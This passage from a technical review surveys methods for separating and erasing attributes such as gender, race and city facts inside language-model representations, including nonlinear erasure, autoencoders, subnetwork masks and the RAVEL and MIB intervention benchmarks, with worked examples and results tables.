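where x is the original vector. The first term removes the attribute, and the others keep g related to the original vector, the current vector and the task label. An unsupervised version omits the last term. After each round, Obliviator computes the functions of g that covary most with x, xᵢ and y and have zero covariance with the attribute. These functions become the input for the next round.

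Akbari and colleagues also tried to erase gender in a single round with a deeper network. Their neural probes then predicted gender no better than chance, which would normally count as success. But a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, was right about 80% of the time, and the neural probes reached similar accuracy when retrained on compressed versions of the vectors. The original vectors still contained gender information, in a form that the first neural probes had failed to learn.

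The researchers trained ten probes for each result, three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy. The best earlier method left gender accuracy 8 points above chance on BERT's original vectors and 14 points above chance on vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned to predict occupation. Obliviator brought both close to chance. Late in the process, even a probe with five hidden layers scored near chance on the biographies it had trained on.

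The method erases gender in rounds, so the loss of other information can be tracked as it accumulates. With fine-tuned BERT, occupation accuracy was still about 85% when gender accuracy had fallen to about 60%. The last few points of gender accuracy were harder to remove. On BERT's original vectors, the unsupervised version took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

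The clearest figures for the whole curve come from the tweets used in the adversarial experiments, where the task was to predict sentiment and the attribute was race. Akbari and colleagues compared samples in which sentiment and race were unrelated with samples in which 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad tweets were in Standard American English.

| Probe accuracy on race | Sentiment accuracy, unrelated | Sentiment accuracy, 80–20 |
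|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 57.8% |

Hiding race lowers task performance by less than one point in the first case and by almost 15 in the second. The difference comes from the correlation between the task and the attribute, which also exists in the biographies.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. With vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B and access to the occupation labels, Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and may not reflect a real link between gender and occupation. This can only be part of the explanation. If g is independent of gender, a classifier that uses only g must predict "nurse" at the same rate for women and men, so it will make mistakes wherever the true rates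 differ.

### Giving the attribute to a decoder

The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues takes a different approach to preserving information. An encoder e turns x into a vector g of 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from g and the attribute value:

L = ‖x − d(e(x), a)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), a)

Because the decoder receives gender separately, g doesn't need to contain it. Here, the attribute-specific component is the gender label. Training uses no occupation labels.

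The method comes with a theorem. If g is independent of a, then

I(x; g) = I(x, a; g) = I(a; g) + I(x; g | a) = H(x | a) − H(x | g, a)

The first step holds because the encoder computes g from x alone, and the last because I(a; g) is zero. H(x | a) doesn't depend on the encoder, so g keeps the most information about x when H(x | g, a), the uncertainty about x given g and a, is smallest. Perfect reconstruction makes this uncertainty zero, so an encoder that achieves it while keeping g independent of a retains as much information about x as any gender-free representation can.

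These are statements about the whole population of texts, and Simai and colleagues say that training on a finite sample may not reach either condition. Part of their theory also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else the vector encodes, which is false for the biographies, since women and men have different occupations. In a simulation that gradually broke this assumption, leakage stayed at chance, but the encoder lost more and more of the quantity correlated with the attribute. It kept the unrelated quantities almost perfectly.

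Even when every assumption holds, the theorem determines how much information g keeps but doesn't guarantee that g keeps what the task needs. In the exclusive-or example, the encoder can output g = u, which is independent of a. The decoder then recovers v from u and a, so the reconstruction is perfect. The choice g = v works just as well. Each keeps one bit about x, the most that any component independent of a can keep. But if the task label is v and the encoder outputs u, g gives the task classifier no information about the label.

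This danger does not seem to have arisen with the biographies. The table shows the results for BERT's original vectors side by side. Simai and colleagues ran both versions of Obliviator themselves.

| Method | Occupation labels used | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 directions | No | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator | No | about 56% | about 56% |
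| Obliviator | Yes | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | No | about 56% | about 74% |

LEOPARD's figures come from weaker probes, which make its results look better than they should. For the other methods, Simai and colleagues trained a neural probe with five hidden layers three times and took the highest accuracy. They report the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do somewhat worse. The autoencoder also performed best on vectors from GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama. On DeepSeek, it kept occupation accuracy at 76.3% with gender at about 57%, compared with 50% to 70% for Obliviator.

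Further probes recovered little more gender information from the biographies. A support vector machine predicted gender with 54.3% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 56.8%. On the tweets from the mention task, where chance is 50.1%, the choice of probe mattered more. A neural probe with four hidden layers predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, while the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%.

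Simai and colleagues also tested independence on the tweets without training a probe. They calculated HSIC on held-out tweets and checked whether it was higher than with randomly shuffled race labels. If race and the vectors were independent, about one test in 20 would come out positive by chance. None of 20 tests came out positive with samples of 1,000 mention tweets, but 13 of 20 did with samples of 5,000. So a weak dependence remains, and an adversary with enough data could detect it.

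The decoder also allows an intervention test, encoding a woman's biography and decoding it as a man's. With BERT, a frozen gender classifier labeled 99.9% of the converted vectors male, and a frozen occupation classifier was right on 78.2%. But simply shifting each vector by the difference between the male and female averages did equally well, with 99.97% and 78.2%.

In a similar experiment with Llama 2 7B, a newly trained probe recovered the person's original gender from 93.8% of the shifted vectors and 63.3% of the vectors produced by the autoencoder. The autoencoder also lowered occupation accuracy from 56.2% to 49.5%, while the shift left it unchanged.

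### Does the removed part belong to one attribute?

Researchers name the part of a representation they erase after the label that guided the removal, but experiments across languages suggest that a single label can correspond to several directions. In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) used English biographies to find a gender direction in multilingual BERT, then removed it from the representations of German and French biographies too. The gap between how often a classifier recognised women's and men's occupations fell from 27.6 to 23.1 points in German, but only from 22.8 to 22.0 in French. With Llama 3.1 8B, removing the English direction slightly widened the gap in both languages.

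Removing a gender direction computed from pooled languages can still leave gender detectable within each language. Suppose the average vectors for women and men differ by (1, 0) in English and (0, 1) in French, with equally many texts in each language. The pooled difference is (½, ½). Removing that direction leaves differences of (½, −½) in English and (−½, ½) in French. These cancel in the combined data, so a linear probe trained on both languages can't detect gender, but one trained on English alone still can.

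Shao and colleagues' method, IMSAE, works through many groups of languages. For each group, it calculates the covariance between the attribute and the vectors left by earlier removals, then removes the direction in which that covariance is strongest. In their main experiments, the first group contains all the languages, which captures what they share, and later steps treat one language at a time.

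Shao and colleagues tested this joint bias subspace on eight languages and five demographic attributes. They report that it reduced bias more than erasure based on one language, even when the data did not include the target language. The models thus seem to encode gender partly in a way shared across languages and partly in ways that vary by language. But IMSAE is linear, so it would not remove an attribute encoded as an exclusive-or in any language.

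Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, give up the idea that the removed part should belong to a single attribute. Their method, OmniDebias, is for models that handle both text and images, and it tries to remove stereotypes while keeping legitimate knowledge about gender, race and age. For each occupation o, it calculates how the hidden vector changes with gender:

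Δ(o) = h(male, o) − h(female, o)

If gender meant the same thing for every occupation, the change from "female CEO" to "male CEO" would equal the change from "female nurse" to "male nurse". In the Janus model, the changes differed from their average by an angle of about 30° on average, across three attributes and three ways of combining text and images. OmniDebias treats the average as legitimate knowledge and the deviation from it as bias:

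δ(o) = Δ(o) − average of Δ over all occupations

This is almost the reverse of LEACE, which removes the difference between the groups' averages and can leave such deviations in place. OmniDebias first removes directions that merely describe the occupation from the deviations. It then extracts the main directions for each attribute and merges them across attributes and modalities into one set, Φ. Finally, it changes the model's weights so that their output no longer contains these directions:

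W → (I − ΦΦᵀ)W

OmniDebias rests on the assumption that the average is legitimate and the deviations are prejudiced. A stereotype that applies to women in every occupation would be part of the average, and the method would keep it. A model might also represent gender differently for nurses and CEOs for harmless reasons, for instance because its layers are nonlinear.

The merging step can't show that biases share a structure, because it returns a set of main directions even when the attributes have nothing in common. Testing an attribute that wasn't used to find Φ gives better evidence. Lin, Yuan and colleagues did this with socioeconomic status and report that fairness improved there too, which suggests that at least some of what they removed is common to several stereotypes.

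## Finding separate subnetworks with masks

A mask removes some of a trained network's weights or units and leaves the rest unchanged. This changes how the network computes a vector, whereas erasure changes the vector after the network has computed it. Researchers who split representations with masks assume that a pre-trained model already computes different attributes in partly different places, so that removing the right weights or units is enough to separate them.

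### Two masks over BERT

Zhang and colleagues learned two masks for BERT, one for each of two attributes, such as the sentiment and genre of a film review. Running BERT with the first mask gives a sentiment vector, z_a, and with the second, a genre vector, z_b. If sentiment is the task, z_a is the general component and z_b is the attribute-specific one.

They tried masking weights and masking activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. An ordinary layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. The masked layer computes one of

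h′ = h · (W ∘ M) or h′ = (h ∘ M) · W

where every entry of the mask M is 0 or 1 and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The first version deletes single connections, and the second switches off whole units. The masks covered the last nine of BERT's twelve layers, though masking only the last six worked just as well.

Deletion is a blunter tool than the extractors of IDBR. In the earlier two-number example, h = (y + a, a), a mask on the two numbers can keep either or both, but every choice that preserves all of y also preserves a. The clean component is the difference between the numbers. A mask on weights can produce it only if some later unit already gives the two numbers equal and opposite weights. (Methods that rotate the vector before selecting parts of it can avoid this limit.)

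### The triplet loss

Zhang and colleagues trained the masks on triplets of texts. For example, x₀ could be a positive horror review, x₁ a positive drama review and x₂ a negative horror review. x₀ then shares its sentiment with x₁ and its genre with x₂. The losses for the two masks are

L_a = max(‖z_a(x₀) − z_a(x₁)‖ − ‖z_a(x₀) − z_a(x₂)‖ + 2, 0)

L_b = max(‖z_b(x₀) − z_b(x₂)‖ − ‖z_b(x₀) − z_b(x₁)‖ + 2, 0)

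L_a is zero once the sentiment vector of the positive horror review is at least 2 units closer to that of the positive drama review than to that of the negative horror review. If these distances are 5 and 6, respectively, the loss is 1. If they are 5 and 8, it is zero. L_b does the same for genre vectors, with the other two reviews swapped.

This loss discourages genre information in z_a but doesn't rule it out. Suppose sentiment and genre are each 0 or 1 and z_a = (10 · sentiment, 3 · genre). The positive horror review is then 3 units from the positive drama review and 10 from the negative horror review. L_a is therefore zero, but a probe could still read the genre perfectly from z_a.

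Where labels were available, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on each component alone. The last loss term, an overlap penalty, counts the positions that both masks keep and averages the count over layers. This pushes the two subnetworks to use different weights.

### Training a mask by gradient descent

Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps, so it can't directly train a mask whose entries must be 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each position a continuous score and set its mask entry to 1 if the score reached a threshold τ and to 0 otherwise. The network uses this binary mask to compute its output.

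A problem remains, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The standard remedy, called the straight-through estimator, calculates the gradient for the mask entry and applies it to the score, as if there were no threshold:

score_ij ← score_ij − η · ∂L/∂M_ij

Here η is the step size. If τ is 0.5, a score of 0.52 with a gradient of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1 falls to 0.49, and the network loses that weight. The loss can bring it back, because for a weight mask

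∂L/∂M_ij = h_i · W_ij · ∂L/∂h′_j

which need not be zero when M_ij is. BERT's own weights never change.

### Results on reviews, tweets and syntax

In the first two tests, Zhang and colleagues trained on the correlated film reviews described earlier and on tweets with a similar 85–15 correlation between toxicity and the author's self-reported race. They then trained a new probe for the other attribute on data without the correlation, so the probe could not do well just by predicting the main label. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

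| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Genre from fresh probe | Toxicity accuracy | Race from fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without fine-tuning | 82.3% | 81.5% | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 85.5% | 70.4% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.8% | 80.3% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| Masked weights | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.4% | 59.8% |
| Masked activations | 88.0% | 79.0% | 71.4% | 63.5% |

Masking weights reduced leakage the most, with no loss of accuracy compared with fine-tuning, but probe accuracy for genre was still 72.0%, far above 50%. A variational autoencoder, which learns a compressed representation from scratch, leaked less genre information (59.0%) but recognised sentiment only 62.1% of the time. The genre vector also revealed sentiment, with probe accuracy of 73.0% for masked weights, 79.0% for masked activations and 75.5% for the adversary.

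On the reviews, they also measured accuracy for each combination of sentiment and genre, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy for the worst combination.

| Correlation in training | Fine-tuned | Adversarial | Masked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–15 | 84.3%, 69.3% | 84.5%, 72.0% | 87.8%, 77.0% |
| 75–25 | 86.8%, 72.0% | 86.5%, 76.8% | 86.3%, 80.5% |
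| 50–50 | 88.5%, 86.0% | 88.0%, 87.0% | 86.8%, 85.3% |

The masks help most when the correlation is strong, and they are slightly worse than the alternatives when there is none.

Some of this benefit may come from the triplets rather than the masks. Positive horror and negative drama reviews make up 15% of the correlated training data, but every triplet contains at least one of them. At least a third of the reviews in the triplets therefore break the correlation, which amounts to rebalancing the data. Zhang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned baseline as minimising "the loss" over BERT's weights, so it is unclear whether that baseline was also trained on the triplets.

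The third test, separating meaning from syntax, compares masks with fine-tuning more clearly. Zhang and colleagues used triplets made up of a sentence and two variants. One variant was the sentence translated into Czech and back, which kept the meaning but changed the syntax. The other kept the function words and replaced the rest with BERT's guesses, which changed the meaning but kept the syntax. They then tested whether each vector could predict which words a sentence contained, how similar two sentences were in meaning, how deep the sentence's parse tree was and what its main constituents were. The masks did at least as well as fine-tuning all of BERT on the same triplets, and sometimes better for the syntax vector. Deletion alone can therefore match full retraining here, although the meaning vector still contained some information about syntax, and the syntax vector some about meaning.

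Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the two finished masks overlap, or what happens without the overlap penalty. A follow-up, *Breaking Down Word Semantics from Pre-trained Language Models through Layer-wise Dimension Selection* (2023), gives some reason to doubt that a second mask adds much. It used masks to select the parts of BERT's hidden vectors that help determine whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. This raised accuracy from 76.8% to 80.2% on one dataset and from 76.4% to 78.1% on another. Adding a second mask for part of speech, with a penalty on overlap, left accuracy at 80.2% on the first dataset and lowered it to 77.6% on the second.

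### Unbiased subnetworks in ordinarily trained models

Zhang and colleagues started from a BERT that had not yet learned the biased task, whereas De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, started from networks already trained on biased data and looked for a less biased subnetwork inside them. In their simplest dataset, BiasedMNIST, the network must recognise handwritten digits. In training, at least 99% of the images of each digit have the same background colour, while in the test images colour is unrelated to the digit.

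Their method, BISE, learns a single mask that deletes whole neurons or image filters. An auxiliary head, which is one linear layer, predicts the bias label b (here the colour) from the bottleneck, the vector z just before the final classifier. With b̂ for the head's prediction, the mask minimises

J = L_r + γ · I(b̂; b)

where L_r is a weighted version of the task loss and γ is 1. Meanwhile the head trains to predict b better, so it acts as an adversary, with the mask in the place of the encoder. After every ten passes through the data, the head trains alone for another 50 to catch up.

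The weights in L_r make rare examples count more. If there are C classes and a share ρ of the images follow the correlation, each of those images has weight 1/(Cρ) and each of the others has weight (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)). With ten digits and ρ = 0.99, the weights are about 0.1 and 90, so a digit on an unusual background counts almost 900 times as much as one on its usual background.

| Dataset and correlation | Attribute to ignore | Original network | Subnetwork | Subnetwork, fine-tuned |
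|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST, 99% | Background colour | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| BiasedMNIST, 99.7% | Background colour | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| BiasedMNIST, 99.9% | Background colour | 10.0% | 15.7% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 95% | Type of image damage | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 99% | Type of image damage | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 76.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
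| Multi-Color MNIST | Two background colours | 58.2% | 60.3% | 70.6% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mention of a sensitive group | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.0% |

The figures for CivilComments, the only text dataset, are for the worst group. The other figures are for test data in which the correlation is absent or all groups count equally. Only the fourth column helps show whether an unbiased subnetwork already existed, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

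The subnetwork was much better than the original in several cases, including the BERT model for toxic comments. But that result depended on using a validation set to choose the best mask found during training; the last mask scored 67.9%. On BiasedMNIST at 99.9%, the original network did no better than chance, and an earlier method that learned its mask from unbiased data reached only 19.9%. De Moura Matos and colleagues conclude that a good subnetwork may not exist when the network has learned almost nothing but the shortcut.

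In an ablation on BiasedMNIST at 99%, a mask trained with neither the weights in L_r nor the mutual information term reached 91.9%. Adding only the L_r weights raised this to 96.0%, adding only the mutual information term lowered it to 91.1%, and adding both raised it to 96.1%. Nearly all the improvement over plain masking therefore comes from giving the rare images more weight. The mutual information term mainly caused the mask to delete more of the network.

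### Is the auxiliary head as good as any attacker?

De Moura Matos and colleagues justify the mutual information term by arguing that I(b̂; b) is an upper limit on I(ŷ; b), the information that the network's answer ŷ gives about the colour. If so, lowering the first also lowers the limit on the second. With H for the uncertainty that remains,

I(b̂; b) − I(ŷ; b) = H(b | ŷ) − H(b | b̂)

If the head is always right, H(b | b̂) is zero and the difference can't be negative. The paper acknowledges that a perfect head "cannot be always ensured". A more serious problem is that a perfect head also makes I(b̂; b) equal to H(b), its maximum. The mask can lower I(b̂; b) only by making the head imperfect, and then the argument no longer guarantees the limit.

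Like any adversary, the head gives only a lower limit on the information in z, because another attacker might extract more from the same vectors. A linear layer, for example, would miss a colour encoded as an exclusive-or. The head also trains on the biased images, where a digit's shape predicts its colour at least 99% of the time. It can therefore predict colour well from shape alone, without learning to find all the colour information in z.

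De Moura Matos and colleagues tested this by training a new classifier to predict colour from z, using images in which colour and digit were unrelated. It was right 97.6% of the time on the original network and 82.1% on the subnetwork, compared with 10% for guessing. If its errors are spread evenly over the other nine colours, its predictions contain about 3.1 bits of information about colour for the original network and 2.1 for the subnetwork, out of a possible 3.3. The subnetwork relies less on colour when it classifies digits, but its vectors still mostly reveal the colour. Adversarial training on tweets also left much information that a new classifier could recover.

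### Where the information lies

Masks also seem to show where a network holds different kinds of information. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the syntax mask kept more in the lower layers and the meaning mask more in the higher ones. To trust such findings, one needs to know how much of the result comes from the network and how much from training the mask. *Break It Down* (2023) points out that if masks on a randomly initialised network gave the same results, they would be no evidence of what the original model had learned.

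Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, tested how much masks can learn by themselves, using BERT and a trained output layer. On labelling parts of speech, the masks scored 93.4% with the pre-trained model, 87.5% with random layers on top of BERT's word vectors, and 71.5% with everything random. On parsing, the figures were 86.9%, 54.3% and 39.8%. Masks can therefore learn a good deal by themselves, especially on tasks where knowing the word is nearly enough. The locations of the weights look more trustworthy, because the weights for parts of speech, parsing and recognising names were concentrated in successively higher layers of the pre-trained model but spread evenly in the model with random layers.

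Zhang and colleagues report no such control, and their masks have a large capacity to learn. A weight mask that covers every matrix in nine layers of BERT has about 64 million entries, whereas BISE used 46,848 for BERT and only 240 for BiasedMNIST.

Low overlap between two masks is also weaker evidence than it seems that they perform different computations. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, then learned a mask for each addition. The masks shared few weights, although the two tasks were identical. Deleting all the weights that a recurrent network needed for the first addition reduced its accuracy on that addition to 2% but left the second at 100%, so the network had learned addition twice. Two masks with no weights in common can therefore perform the same computation. Similarly, a sentiment mask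 and a genre mask with no overlap could both encode genre.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found something similar in language models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They learned masks over attention heads and neurons for single facts, such as a country's official language, in different question formats. Their masks had to meet stricter conditions than Zhang and colleagues' did. Deleting the selected components had to spoil the answer in that format, while leaving answers about other facts and in other formats intact. Copying the components' activity into a prompt with the country's name blanked out had to restore the answer.

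In one 7-billion-parameter model, deletion lowered accuracy on the targeted format by 29% to 89% and on everything else by at most 8%. Copying recovered 69% or more of the lost accuracy. The masks for different formats of the same fact barely overlapped, even when training did not require them to be separate. These results are good evidence that the selected components matter for a particular kind of question, but Elhelo and colleagues caution that such a subset does not necessarily "fully" encode the fact.

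Deleting the components for one format doesn't remove the fact from the model. In a test on the countries of famous landmarks, deletion lowered accuracy by between 20% and 72%, depending on the format, when the model had to answer directly. When the model could reason step by step first, the loss was between 12% and 30%, and deleting the components for other formats lowered accuracy more than it did with direct answers. Reasoning apparently let the model reach the same fact through parts of the network that the mask had left in place.

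## Isolating facts about cities inside a language model

Elhelo and colleagues tested their masks partly by copying the activity of selected components from one run of a model into another. The benchmark *RAVEL* (2024) uses this kind of copying as its main test of separation. Researchers can check whether they can change one fact about a city inside a model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing the city's continent or language.

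When a language model processes the name "Paris", it computes a vector that its later layers can use to answer questions about all these facts. Jing Huang and colleagues, who built RAVEL (a different group from the Huang and colleagues behind IDBR), compared methods for finding the part of this vector that holds one particular fact. That part is the attribute-specific component, and the rest of the vector, which should hold everything else about the city, serves as the general component. None of the methods retrains the language model.

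The benchmark covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Jing Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and kept the 800 cities and 90 question wordings that the model handled best. It answered 97.1% of these questions correctly, so a wrong answer after an intervention is probably due to the intervention.

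### Copying part of one city into another

Suppose that someone has found a component that may hold the continent. Testing it on Paris and Tokyo takes four steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the vector that a chosen layer computes at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and pause at the same layer, at the last token of "Paris".
3. Replace the component in the Paris vector with the one from the Tokyo vector, leave the rest alone, and let the remaining layers finish.
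4. Read the answer. If it is "Asia" instead of "Europe", the component has carried the continent across.

The same swap should not affect other facts, so the tester repeats the last three steps with "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

In symbols, let the rows of W be k directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1. They define the component, and the swap is

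h_new = (I − WᵀW) · h_base + WᵀW · h_source

Paris is the base city here, and Tokyo is the source city. For cities, Jing Huang and colleagues made the swap in layer 16 of 32, where the vector has 4,096 numbers.

### The Cause, Iso and Disentangle scores

Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the model gives the source city's answer after the swap. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about another attribute for which it still gives the base city's answer, averaged over all the other attributes. Disentangle is the average of the two:

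Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The following table uses invented answers to show what a model might output after a component meant to hold the country is swapped.

| Base city ← source city | Country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris ← Tokyo | Japan | Asia | French |
| Cairo ← Lima | Peru | South America | Spanish |
| Oslo ← Nairobi | Kenya | Europe | Norwegian |
| Madrid ← Beijing | Spain | Europe | Spanish |

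The country changed as intended in three of the four rows, so Cause is 75%. The continent stayed the same in two rows (50%) and the language in three (75%), so Iso is 62.5%. Disentangle is therefore 68.75%.

Copying a component that holds no information about the cities would leave every answer unchanged. If the two cities never share an attribute value, Cause is 0% and Iso is 100%, so the Disentangle score is 50%. Copying the whole vector, if it works perfectly, changes every answer and so also scores 50%. A method has therefore separated something only if it scores well above 50%, and readers need both Cause and Iso to see how a poor method fails.

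### Distributed alignment search

The directions in W need not line up with individual numbers in the vector. Suppose a model stores a country c and a language l, each 0 or 1, as

h = (c + l, c − l)

Let the base city have c = 0 and l = 1, so h = (1, −1), and the source city have c = 1 and l = 0, so h = (1, 1). Copying the first number from the source to the base changes nothing, and copying the second changes both the country and the language. The average of the two numbers is c, so combining the source's average with the base's difference changes only the country, giving h = (2, 0), where c = 1 and l = 1.

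Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions by training. It rotates the vector into new coordinates and treats the first k of them as the component. For each pair of cities, it makes the swap, runs the rest of the frozen model and calculates the loss

L_cause = CE(answer about the target attribute, source city's value)

where CE is cross-entropy. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation. This loss rewards changing the target attribute but doesn't penalise changing others, so DAS may choose a component that carries half the city's facts with it.

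Jing Huang and colleagues added the missing penalty in multi-task DAS, or MDAS. If there are m other attributes, its loss is

L = L_cause + (1/m) · Σ CE(answer about another attribute, base city's value)

The first term puts the target attribute into the component, and the second keeps the other attributes out.

Even the best rotation can't separate some pairs of attributes that a linear formula can. In the earlier example, h = (y + a, a), a method that swaps y exactly has to read the difference between the two numbers but change only the first. DAS reads and writes along the same directions. If it uses the direction (1, −1), changing y from 0 to 1 gives the right y but also lowers a by a half. Some of the entanglement that DAS finds could therefore come from this restriction.

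### How the methods compare

The other methods differ mainly in what they learn from. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and the sparse autoencoder learned 16,384 features from Wikipedia sentences. Neither method uses the attributes, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to choose the relevant directions or features. An adversarial probe finds the directions whose removal makes a linear classifier fail, much as linear erasure does. The last method learns a mask over the individual numbers in the vector by training on swaps, as DAS does.

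The table gives results for entities that played no part in training.

| Method | Cause, cities | Iso, cities | Disentangle, cities | Disentangle, all five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | – | – | – | 40.5% |
| PCA | 42.2% | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7% | 81.9% | 52.8% | 48.6% |
| Adversarial probe | 46.2% | 51.6% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Mask | 61.0% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 52.2% |
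| Multi-task mask | 59.9% | 63.8% | 61.8% | 53.7% |
| DAS | 73.0% | 51.3% | 62.1% | 56.5% |
| MDAS | 57.1% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 60.1% |

MDAS is clearly the best method on cities. It scores 38.5 points higher than DAS on Iso and 15.9 points lower on Cause. Across all five types, it scores 60.1%, which is only about ten points more than doing nothing would score, and several methods score lower than doing nothing.

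DAS, MDAS and the masks had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring. The sparse autoencoder had the further disadvantage of rebuilding the vector imperfectly, so using it can disturb the model even when nothing is swapped.

MDAS can fail, as it did on verbs, where its average Cause was 8.8% and its Iso 90.2%, for a Disentangle score of 49.5%. For the past tense, DAS found a component with a Cause of 92.0% and an Iso of 11.9%, while the MDAS component had 1.2% and 88.4%. The past tense is hard to change alone because a model that now takes "walk" to be "talk" will change "walks" as well as "walked". When MDAS can't change the target alone, it can still satisfy most of its objective with a component that changes almost nothing.

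### Which facts stayed entangled

The scores for single attributes show how much DAS changed by accident.

| City attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8% | 30.1% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Continent | 86.4% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Language | 74.0% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
| Latitude | 63.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% | 91.4% |
| Longitude | 56.6% | 50.3% | 46.0% | 93.1% |
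| Time zone | 74.0% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 92.9% |

With DAS, swapping any of the components tended to change the continent and the time zone too. The name of a time zone usually begins with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai". MDAS greatly reduced these side effects, but even MDAS could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. These pairs were hard to separate with all five methods that learned from attribute labels or swaps. Language and continent were easier to separate.

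Such failures may be due more to the model than to the method. If Llama 2's later layers infer a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language. No component could then score well on both Cause and Iso, because the change in language would lower its Iso score despite being correct. Results across layers give some evidence that the model separates its facts gradually. MDAS found a component for the country with fairly high Cause from layer 8 onwards, but its Iso was only about 0.5 at layer 8 and rose to 0.8 at layer 16.

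### Having a fact and using it

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) explains that a probe shows whether a vector contains information, while a causal claim is about whether the network uses it. Suppose a vector contains two copies of a city's country, and later layers use only the first. A probe can predict the country perfectly from either copy, so it can't reveal that the model ignores the second. Swapping the second copy can, because the model's answers don't change.

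RAVEL contains a less clear example of the same thing. Linear probes predicted the continent of unseen cities with 96% accuracy. But when the researchers swapped in the source city's values along the directions that the adversarial probe had found for continent, the model output the source city's continent only 21.0% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the probe accuracies come from layer 7 and the swaps from layer 16. The researchers also chose the number of directions by the Disentangle score, so using more directions might have given a higher Cause score.

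Swapping can also work where probing does poorly. Probes predicted the latitude of unseen cities with only 18% accuracy, while swapping the DAS component transferred the latitude in 63.2% of cases. A probe has to learn which pattern represents each of more than a hundred latitudes, and there may be few training examples of each. Swapping doesn't require learning this mapping, because the model's later layers turn the copied pattern into an answer.

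For the same reason, an intervention can't replace a probe for detecting leakage. A swap can succeed completely even if the general component still holds a copy of the country information that the model never uses.

A successful swap can also be misleading. Muratore and Mathis warn that a component may change the output through a pathway unrelated to the attribute it supposedly holds. Suppose two numbers in the vector, (u, v), are (1, 0) for Tokyo and (0, 0) for Paris. The model normally works out the country from other numbers. It ignores u, but it would answer "Japan" if v rose above 0.4. Swapping in Tokyo's value along the direction halfway between u and v changes the Paris vector from (0, 0) to (½, ½). Because v is now above 0.4, the model answers "Japan". The swap counts as a success, though the model normally uses neither number to answer.

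### Results on newer models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL's questions about a city's country, continent and language in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Half of the questions are about the target attribute, whose value should change to the source city's, and half are about another attribute, whose value should stay the same. Accuracy over all the questions is therefore close to a Disentangle score. Their version of DAS trains on both kinds of question, which makes it similar to MDAS.

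The table shows accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3.1. The row for random directions comes from Muratore and Mathis, who ran this control later.

| Component | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 62% | 51% | 57% |
| Whole vector | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Mask on individual numbers | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| DAS | 83% | 64% | 70% |

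Random directions score above 50% on continent and language, probably because the two cities sometimes share a continent or a language, in which case the unchanged answer is correct. DAS beats random directions by 21 points on continent and by 13 each on country and language, so its 64% on country is a modest result.

The results on Llama and Gemma differ only slightly, although Mueller and colleagues describe those on Llama as weaker. DAS reached 85%, 67% and 70% on Gemma, and masks did better on Llama for two of the three attributes.

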